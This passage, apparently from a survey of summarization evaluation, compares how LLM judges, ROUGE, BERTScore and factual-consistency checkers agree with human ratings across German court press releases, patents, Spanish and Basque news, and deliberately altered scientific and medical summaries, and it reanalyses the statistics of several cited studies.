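*CourtPressGER* (Nagl, Elganayni and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger judge on longer texts. Germany's highest courts publish press releases about their rulings, which average about 10,800 tokens, and the researchers had language models write such releases from the rulings. For 14 cases, three annotators, one of them a licensed attorney, ranked the releases from ten set-ups and the court's own without knowing which was which. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the releases from 1 to 10 for factual accuracy, completeness, clarity, structure and similarity to the court's release.

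The judge's scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with the human ranking, which means they put 41 of the 45 pairs of set-ups in the same order as the humans did. But the set-ups ranged from a weak 7-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o, so cruder measures could rank them too. By a count from the published scores, ROUGE-1 put 40 of the pairs in the human order. The study therefore shows that a strong judge can rank very unequal systems on long legal texts, but not that it does this better than word overlap.

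BERTScore did fail in this test, putting only 25 pairs in the right order. It gave its highest score to a version of the Teuken model that the researchers had trained on the courts' press releases, but people ranked that version ninth of the ten set-ups. Like BRIO on news, the trained model had probably learned to sound like the references without matching their content.

The annotators consistently ranked the courts' own releases first, so these references are a better standard than the bullet points in CNN/DailyMail. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports a similar result for five collections that include very long and multilingual documents. On a 5-point scale, people rated human-written summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries for informativeness and faithfulness, but they found summaries by GPT and Claude more coherent.

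Some cases are too long for an evaluator to check in one reading. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) evaluates summaries of US civil rights lawsuits whose documents total between 32,000 and 512,000 tokens. A language model extracts 26 listed items, such as the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought, from the machine's summary and an expert's, then compares them instead of giving an overall rating. An item with a single value scores 1 if the two values are equal, 0.5 if one contains the other and 0 otherwise. A second step compares facts outside the list, because 78% of the expert summaries contained some, with an average of 6.8.

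Human annotators spent 160 hours doing the same extraction and comparison steps so that the researchers could check the models' work. The open-weight models GPT-oss and Qwen3 did about as well as GPT-5, which suggests that a narrow, well-defined comparison doesn't need the strongest model as the judge. But this checked only the individual steps. A lawyer's overall opinion of a summary could still differ from its total score, as the oncologists' opinions differed from TBFact's scores.

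The method depends on an expert's summary, which takes one to four hours to write. Dou and colleagues therefore built an agent that fills in the list directly from the case documents. It can search the files, open up to 10,000 tokens at a time, and record each item with the passage that supports it. The agent used 36% to 54% fewer tokens than reading everything and was competitive in accuracy, but extracting the items from the expert's summary worked better.

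Smaller checkers need a similar search step, because many of them accept only short inputs. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) found the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, had the checker score the summary sentence against each of them, and kept the highest score. They then averaged these scores over the whole summary. To test the checkers, they had GPT-4o edit the summaries without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or rewording statements as equivalent negations. A reliable checker should give the original and edited summaries the same score.

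None of the six checkers was fully stable. MiniCheck's scores changed least, but even they shifted when a summary of a court judgment stated a fact through a negation. AlignScore's scores for court judgments dropped sharply after paraphrasing. Adding two sentences on either side of each retrieved sentence raised AlignScore's average for the court judgments from 0.36 to 0.64 but barely changed SummaC's scores.

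This test had no human ratings, so the results cannot establish which scores were right, and GPT-4o may have changed the meaning of some summaries. Without the extra sentences, MiniCheck averaged 0.47 on the court judgments and 0.11 on science-fiction stories, whose summaries were written by experts. A pass mark chosen for the court judgments would therefore reject nearly all the science-fiction summaries.

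### Patents: ten pairs of systems

Word overlap seems to work best on patents in the 2026 study. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.80 with human ratings of faithfulness, and two combinations of judges reached 1.00. Nguyen and colleagues collected the ratings themselves, in a dataset called PatentSumEval. Three master's students in computing and engineering rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, summaries of 30 patents on communication and streaming technology.

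Nguyen and colleagues published what appear to be the same ratings in 2024, along with scores for each system, so anyone can redo the calculation. GPT-4 was the judge in that study. These are the averages for faithfulness:

| System | People | ROUGE-1 | SummaC | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.35 | 0.431 | 0.760 | 3.90 |
| XLNet | 2.88 | 0.523 | 0.925 | 2.90 |
| BART | 2.78 | 0.366 | 0.936 | 2.87 |
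| LongT5 | 2.08 | 0.297 | 0.474 | 1.57 |
| HUPD-T5 | 2.02 | 0.233 | 0.914 | 2.20 |

Five systems make ten pairs. ROUGE-1 reverses one pair, GPT-3.5 and XLNet, and orders the other nine correctly, so τ is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.80. A random ranking of five systems reaches 0.80 or more about once in 24 tries. Nguyen and colleagues tried about 20 conventional scores, so one or two might well reach 0.80 by luck.

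GPT-4 and ROUGE-1 each put one pair of systems in the wrong order, so both get a Kendall's τ of 0.80, but GPT-4's mistake is much smaller. It swaps LongT5 and HUPD-T5, which people rated only 0.07 points apart. ROUGE-1 ranks XLNet above GPT-3.5, even though people rated GPT-3.5 almost 1.5 points higher. Pearson's r, which takes the size of the gaps into account, is 0.94 for GPT-4 and 0.63 for ROUGE-1. A correlation of 1.00 requires getting LongT5 and HUPD-T5 in the right order, but with 30 summaries per system, a gap of 0.07 could easily disappear in a new sample. The perfect scores in the 2026 study are therefore hardly better evidence than a 0.80.

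The 2026 paper suggests that ROUGE-1 works on patents because the exact wording of a claim has legal force. This is reasonable in principle, since a model can get an important term wrong. LongT5 turned RIBS, an abbreviation for a method of synchronising radio networks, into "bribs". But ROUGE-1 would count that as one wrong word among many, and it gave its highest score to XLNet, which copied long phrases and whole sentences. SummaC also gives high scores to copied text, but its correlation with human ratings was zero. It gave 0.914 to HUPD-T5, which joined copied fragments into text that made little sense and got the lowest human rating for faithfulness.

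### Spanish and Basque news

Almost all the comparisons so far used English. Barnes, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Summarization Metrics for Spanish and Basque*, built a collection called BASSE to test the same measures in Spanish, which is widely spoken, and Basque, which has few language resources. Five language models summarised 45 newspaper articles in each language using four prompts. Counting each pairing of model and prompt as a system, this gave 20 systems and 900 summaries per language. The collection has 2,040 summaries across both languages, including the newspapers' subheadings and summaries written by the annotators.

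Linguists and engineers experienced in this kind of work rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Coherence, consistency and fluency have the same meaning as in *SummEval*. BASSE splits *SummEval*'s remaining criterion into "relevance", which measures whether everything in the summary is important, and "5W1H", which measures whether the summary includes the important who, what, when, where, why and how.

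In the last round of joint annotation, alpha ranged from 0.44 to 0.72 for Basque but only from 0.19 to 0.39 for Spanish. Most of the Spanish summaries were good, so their ratings fell in a narrow range, which lowers alpha. Each pair of annotators gave the same fluency rating to 83% to 90% of the Spanish summaries.

ROUGE and BERTScore compared each summary with human-written ones. The judge models also received a human-written summary, which the prompt presented as an answer scoring 5, and the rubric for one criterion at a time. The table gives Kendall correlations over the 20 systems, Basque first and then Spanish. With 20 systems, random scores would usually give correlations between −0.32 and 0.32.

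| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance (no padding) | 5W1H (no omissions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.35 / −0.21 | 0.36 / 0.16 | 0.24 / 0.02 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.11 / 0.26 | 0.31 / −0.26 | 0.53 / 0.36 | 0.03 / −0.32 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.04 / 0.23 | 0.16 / −0.02 | 0.57 / 0.63 | −0.26 / −0.54 |
| Length | −0.27 / −0.36 | −0.26 / −0.25 | −0.22 / 0.00 | −0.68 / −0.44 | 0.34 / 0.48 |
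| Prometheus 2 8x7B | −0.07 / −0.22 | 0.27 / −0.13 | 0.18 / −0.03 | 0.10 / −0.06 | 0.60 / 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.03 / −0.04 | 0.11 / −0.10 | −0.23 / −0.10 | 0.53 / 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.66 / 0.43 | 0.39 / −0.12 | 0.32 / −0.20 | −0.08 / −0.13 | 0.74 / 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 / 0.59 | 0.43 / 0.03 | 0.59 / −0.03 | 0.38 / 0.15 | 0.70 / 0.70 |

GPT-4o was the best judge overall. The open-weight judges did well only on 5W1H, and Qwen2.5 did no better with 72 billion parameters than with 7 billion. Prometheus 2's developers trained it specifically to grade other models' answers, but mainly in English. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the ability to judge carries over to other languages less easily than other skills do. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap between proprietary and open judges may have narrowed since then.

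Some of GPT-4o's success probably comes from the prompts that produced the summaries. One of the four asked for answers to the six 5W1H questions, and the models often responded with a list. The rubric gives a list of points at most 3 for coherence, and summaries from that prompt averaged 2.62 in Basque and 3.03 in Spanish, about a point below those from the other prompts. A judge with the rubric could therefore get much of the coherence ranking right just by recognising lists. The same prompt also produced the highest 5W1H ratings in Spanish and some of the highest in Basque, and answers labelled "who" or "when" are easy for a judge to find.

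Similarity measures agreed with human ratings of relevance better than the language-model judges did. Padding a summary lowers its BERTScore precision against the human summary. In Basque, length alone predicted relevance about as well, since longer summaries contained more that the annotators considered unimportant. Both measures favour shorter summaries, which makes them misleading about omissions. In Spanish, where short summaries matched the reference well but left things out, BERTScore precision had a correlation of −0.54 with ratings of 5W1H (who, what, when, where, why and how). Using it as a general quality score would favour summaries that omit more.

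Every method was weakest on faithfulness. The highest correlation with consistency in Basque was GPT-4o's 0.43. In Spanish the strongest was −0.45, for the share of three-word runs in a summary that don't occur in the article, so the best guide to errors was again how little a system copied. ROUGE-3, which had a correlation of 0.71 with consistency on *SummEval*, got 0.20 in Basque and 0.31 in Spanish, where BASSE has no extractive systems for it to detect. The Spanish summaries averaged 4.68 for consistency and the annotators agreed least on this criterion, so there was also little for any measure to predict.

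Fluency in Spanish was even harder to test. Nineteen of the 20 systems averaged between 4.83 and 5.00, so their ranking is mostly chance. The other was Claude with a prompt that often made it answer in English, which lowered its average to 2.69. Averages varied more in Basque, where Command R+ averaged only 2.64, and agreement with human ratings reached 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for ROUGE-2.

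## Summaries altered on purpose, and readers with their own questions

When nearly every summary is good, as in the Spanish collection, human ratings can't show whether a measure gives bad ones lower scores. Researchers can instead alter summaries on purpose. If someone pastes irrelevant sentences into a summary, the altered version should clearly score lower, and nobody has to rate either version. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, ran a set of such tests on similarity measures and language-model judges. They then asked 20 people to compare summaries that answered the participants' own questions.

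### Five alterations

The researchers took 50 documents from each of four scientific collections. arXiv and PubMed pair research articles with their abstracts, SciTLDR has one-sentence summaries of computer science papers, and eLife has summaries that editors write for lay readers. They altered the human-written summaries in five ways:

| Alteration | What changes | How a good score should respond |
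|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences | Up to five sentences from other documents, added one at a time | Fall at each step |
| Building up | The summary grows from nothing, one sentence at a time | Rise at each step |
| Lengthening | About 50% longer, with no new information | Stay within 5% |
| Shortening | About 50% shorter, with every fact kept | Stay within 5% |
| Another audience | Rewritten for an undergraduate, a journalist or a domain expert | Fall |

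Llama 3.3 70B did the rewriting for the last three and was also one of the two judges. The other judge was Prometheus-7B, a small version of the trained judge Prometheus 2. For each test, Cachola and colleagues report the Spearman correlation between the amount of alteration and the average score, and a match rate, the share of steps at which the score moved as expected.

The table shows selected results. The middle columns give correlations. In the last two columns, "stable" means that the score changed by less than 5%.

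| Measure | Unrelated sentences (ideal −1) | Building up (ideal 1) | Lengthened | Shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | −1.00 | −0.63 | Fell | Fell |
| BERTScore | Undefined | Undefined | Fell | Fell |
| Llama, relevance | −0.10 | 0.42 | Stable | Stable |
| Llama, fluency | 0.65 | 0.58 | Rose | Rose |
| Llama, informativeness | 0.85 | 0.42 | Rose | Rose |
| Llama, overall | −0.14 | 0.58 | Rose | Stable |
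| Prometheus, relevance | −0.56 | −0.20 | Stable | Fell |
| Prometheus, fluency | −0.72 | 0.20 | Rose | Rose |
| Prometheus, informativeness | 0.75 | −0.11 | Rose | Rose |
| Prometheus, overall | −0.37 | −0.04 | Rose | Rose |

### Unrelated sentences and missing ones

Most overlap measures fell every time an unrelated sentence was added. The arithmetic is simple. Take this reference summary of the bridge story, which has 24 words:

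> The Harbour Road bridge will close to lorries from 1 June. Engineers found cracks in two of its supports. Repairs will cost £3 million.

A summary identical to its 24-word reference has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 1. Appending "Visitor numbers at the museum rose last year" adds eight words and no new matches, so F1 drops to 2 × 24 / (32 + 24), or 0.86. Another unrelated eight-word sentence lowers it to 0.75. BERTScore also fell at every step, according to its match rate, although its correlation was undefined.

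The judges were erratic. Llama's scores fell clearly only for coherence and the share of claims that the source supports. The scores that fell clearly for Prometheus were mostly different ones, including relevance and fluency. Both judges rated summaries as more informative when they contained more sentences from unrelated papers, probably because the prompts included the source document only for rating relevance and consistency. Without the source, a judge can't tell that a sentence comes from another paper.

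Adding a summary's sentences one at a time should favour overlap measures, but ROUGE-1's average rose at only about 4 of 15 steps. Cachola and colleagues conclude that overlap measures score partial summaries above complete ones, and suggest that length normalisation rewards short openings. That can't be right if the reference was the complete summary, because each added sentence raises recall while precision stays perfect. When the bridge summary is its own reference, for example, F1 is 0.63 for the first sentence, 0.88 for the first two and 1 for all three.

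The reference was therefore probably some other text, which the paper doesn't identify. The audience test also suggests this, because ROUGE-L gave at least one rewrite a higher average than the original, which would be impossible if the original were the reference. The test is weak evidence against word overlap until someone repeats it with a known reference.

The Llama judge apparently did little more than distinguish a summary from an empty text. Its correlations on the qualities it rated look good, at 0.42 to 0.58, but its match rates were only 0.07 and 0.13. Cachola and colleagues attribute the low rates to noisy scores, though a simpler explanation fits the numbers. The summary grows from an empty text to 15 sentences, which makes 16 versions. A score that rises once, when the first sentence appears, and then stays flat has a Spearman correlation of 0.42 and a match rate of 1/15, or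 0.07. Those are the judge's figures for relevance, consistency and informativeness. A score that rises with each of the first two sentences and then stays flat gets 0.58 and 0.13, which are the judge's figures for coherence, fluency and the overall score. Prometheus did not reliably distinguish even a summary from an empty text.

A larger experiment on omissions supports this reading. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied notes that AI systems write to summarize recorded medical consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered one. They tested eight judge designs, each of which received the transcript, and measured how often the flawed note scored below the correct one, where chance is 0.5.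 The designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones.

Rewording the prompt, taking votes and optimising the prompt automatically didn't solve the problem. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one helped, but still missed most of the omissions. A pipeline that did this in separate steps caught 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. A single long prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

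Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves the judge no text to examine, whereas a list of facts gives it something to look for. Their standard is strict, since a doctor may leave a fact out of a note on purpose. But a judge has to detect that a fact is missing before it can decide whether leaving it out was reasonable.

### Is it length or rewording?

The correlations tell us little about the lengthening and shortening tests, because each test compares only two versions, the original and the rewrite. The Spearman correlation can therefore only be 1, −1 or, if the scores tie exactly, 0. BLANC, a measure that uses only the source document, has a correlation of 1 in both tests, which counts as a failure, even though its score moved by less than 5% in each. The 5% criterion is more informative, and most measures failed that too.

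A measure that rewards length should rise when a summary gets longer and fall when it gets shorter. ROUGE-1 and BERTScore fell in both cases, probably because the wording had changed. The judges' fluency and informativeness scores rose in both cases. The judges may have preferred prose polished by a language model, which would fit the evidence that they favour machine-written summaries. Or Llama may have improved the writing, in which case higher fluency scores would be correct. Either way, this test doesn't show that the judges reward length.

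Zarei and colleagues provide better evidence for that. Their four judges compared pairs of *Guardian* summaries before and after the researchers controlled the length. In the first drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which the judge chose a winner, though it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then used a program to count the words and report the difference from the target length to the summariser, and repeated this until the length was right. When the summaries in a pair differed by about one word on average, the longer one won 57%.

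Some of the original preference may have been justified, because a longer summary can hold more of the article. Human ratings are needed to tell this apart from a bias towards length. Still, researchers comparing two systems should make the summaries equal in length, and asking for a length in the prompt is not enough. GPT-OSS-120b's first drafts came within 10% of the target length 60% of the time, and GLM-4.5-Air's only 7%. To control for length, Fang and colleagues kept only articles whose human summaries had 95 to 105 words and asked the models for 100 words.

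### Small factual errors

Several teams have added factual errors to summaries on purpose. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to change a few words in every sentence of human-written film summaries so that each sentence became false. ROUGE-L, computed against the original summary, fell from 100 to 81.6, and BERTScore fell from 100 to 92.2. The paper's own score, which checks each claim separately and also draws on a graph of the characters' relationships, fell from 95.4 to 40.8.

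A drop of 18 points in ROUGE-L is not small by the standards of research papers, but an accurate paraphrase would often lower the score more. The claim-based measure also agreed best with human ratings of factual accuracy. On summaries of whole books, its Spearman correlation with those ratings was 0.47, compared with −0.18 for ROUGE-L and −0.13 for BERTScore.

Splitting the text into claims also helped in a test on answers to questions. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) made five versions of each correct answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one full of errors. For an answer about American Independence Day, they changed first the month, then the year as well, and the last version had the colonies escaping Spanish rule. Scores based on separate claims followed the growing number of errors better than a judge's single rating did. The paper also describes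 *GO FIGURE*, a 2021 experiment on summaries in which ROUGE sometimes gave higher scores to versions with more errors.

Judges treat some errors as worse than others. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) put one error at a time into news summaries and had Prometheus-7B and another trained judge, Themis, rate them from 1 to 5. Themis typically gave a 2 to summaries with a swapped name or a reversed statement, and a 4 to those with a wrong verb tense. Prometheus typically gave a 1 for the two serious errors and a 4 for most others. This order is sensible, but Vasava and Jiang kept only the pairs of original and altered summaries whose rating changed, so the results show how harshly the judges penalize an error when it changes the rating, not how often they miss one.

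### When the alteration goes wrong

These tests depend on the alteration doing what the researchers intended, which may not have happened in the long-document test by Mujahid and colleagues. When GPT-4o restated facts using negations, MiniCheck's average score for court judgments fell from 0.84 to 0.40, and UniEval's fell from 0.82 to 0.39. The researchers treat these drops as a weakness of the measures.

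Their own check casts doubt on that. An entailment model classified 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated versions as contradicting the original summary, compared with 5% or less for every other kind of rewording. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a sentence can look contradictory on its own while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But in their published example, the original says that certain programs learn from observations of fluid dynamics and the rewrite says they do not, so a lower MiniCheck score for the rewrite would be correct.

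Even when texts are altered successfully, the measures that best follow the alterations may not be the ones that best follow human ratings. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tested this by having language models alter texts at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase to severe invention. They ranked a set of measures by how closely their scores followed the level of alteration, ranked them again by how closely they followed human ratings, and correlated the two rankings. On Czech question answering, the correlation often exceeded 0.9. On news summaries, it ranged from 0.04, when Llama 3.3 70B altered the texts, to 0.83, when Qwen 3 30B did.

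Some of the disagreement may arise because the human ratings in the news collection reflected how many of the reference summary's facts a summary conveyed, while much of the deliberate damage consisted of false statements. A measure could agree closely with those ratings but fail to detect false statements, or the reverse. Alteration tests are therefore better for finding a specific weakness, such as failing to detect omissions, than for choosing the best measure overall.

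Cachola and colleagues' audience test has a similar problem. It assumes that rewriting a summary for another audience makes it worse, but an abstract rewritten for a journalist may be clearer to most people. The correlation also treats the versions for an undergraduate, a journalist and an expert as three increasing degrees of damage, though they have no natural order. A measure that scored the original above all three rewrites could get a correlation anywhere from −1 to −0.2, depending on how it ordered the rewrites, and −0.2 counts as a failure.

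### Twenty readers and 140 questions

Asking readers is an easier way to establish whether a summary suits them. Cachola and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and undergraduates. Each filled in a profile with their expertise, field and purpose, then asked up to eight questions they wanted answered. For each question, the system retrieved the abstracts of ten scientific papers. Two models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1, each wrote two summaries of the abstracts, one with the reader's profile and one without. The reader compared the four summaries in a knockout tournament and could answer "neither". This produced 420 comparisons for 140 questions.

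Readers mostly preferred DeepSeek's summaries, which won 73% of the first-round comparisons with Llama's. Profiles helped a little, and when readers chose a summary in the final round, they chose the one written with the profile 63% of the time. In a regression that controlled for the models, the profile multiplied the odds of a DeepSeek summary winning by an estimated 1.86 (95% interval 1.01 to 3.42).

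The automatic scores barely matched these choices. Krippendorff's alpha between the scores and the readers had these ranges:

| Measures | Lowest alpha | Highest alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional measures | −0.03 (BERTScore) | 0.17 (SummaQA) |
| Prometheus-7B as judge | −0.15 (claims relevant to the reader) | 0.16 (coherence) |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | −0.18 (informativeness) | 0.05 (claims supported by the source) |

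With 420 comparisons, each figure is uncertain by about 0.1 either way, and somewhat more because each reader made many of them. Most of the alphas can't be distinguished from zero.

The readers' choices were partly predictable. A rule that always picked DeepSeek's summary over Llama's would have matched them in 73% of those first-round pairs, which corresponds to an alpha of about 0.46. These scores failed to predict that pattern. The study doesn't show how much better they could have done, because no reader made the same comparison twice.

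We can learn little about the similarity measures from this result, because no human had written a summary for these questions. Cachola and colleagues instead used the titles of the ten papers, joined together, as the reference, so ROUGE gave higher scores to summaries that repeated words from the titles. SummaQA, the best of the traditional measures, scores summaries using questions and answers and normally draws on the source document, here the abstracts.

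The test was fairer to the judges, since their prompts described the reader and the question. One problem is that the study counted a judge's verdict as "neither" if its ratings of two summaries were less than half a point apart on the 5-point scale. The judges gave whole numbers, so this meant equal ratings, which are likely for two competent summaries of the same abstracts. Readers answered "neither" in only 39 of the 420 comparisons, or about 9%.

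A judge that often ties can have an alpha near zero even if its choices usually match readers' choices. Suppose readers choose a summary 90% of the time, the judge ties on 60% of the pairs, and the two agree 75% of the time when both choose. They then give the same answer in 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 33% of cases. Chance agreement, calculated from their pooled answers, is also 33%, so alpha is about zero. If the judge chose at random whenever it didn't tie, alpha would be −0.14. Cachola and colleagues interpret their negative values as systematic disagreement with readers, but frequent ties could produce most of them. The paper doesn't report how often the judges tied.

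Neither judge was strong by 2026 standards, and Llama was also judging its own summaries, which readers liked less, so the study can't establish how a current model would do. It also doesn't test faithfulness, because readers chose the summary that better met their needs and nobody checked the summaries against the abstracts. A reader might well have preferred a summary with an invented finding, and a faithfulness score that disagreed with that choice would be correct.

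The most useful failure involved two scores the researchers designed for this purpose. One measured the share of a summary's claims that a judge considered relevant to the reader. The other had the judge list what the reader would need and counted how much of it the summary covered. Both scores had alphas between −0.15 and −0.09 with both judges. Cachola and colleagues point out that both scores rely on a model's guess about what someone needs and count every need equally. The oncologists in the tumour-board study also accepted summaries that left out many of the facts on a checklist.

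*Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) describes another way to use a reader's profile. Its judge looks for specific ways a summary fails to suit the reader, rates how serious each one is and adds up the results by category. To test the judge, six annotators rated 48 personalised meeting summaries on the same seven categories. All six rated every summary, so most of them were judging on behalf of somebody else. This avoids having to find 20 people with real questions, but the annotators again have to guess what the reader wants.
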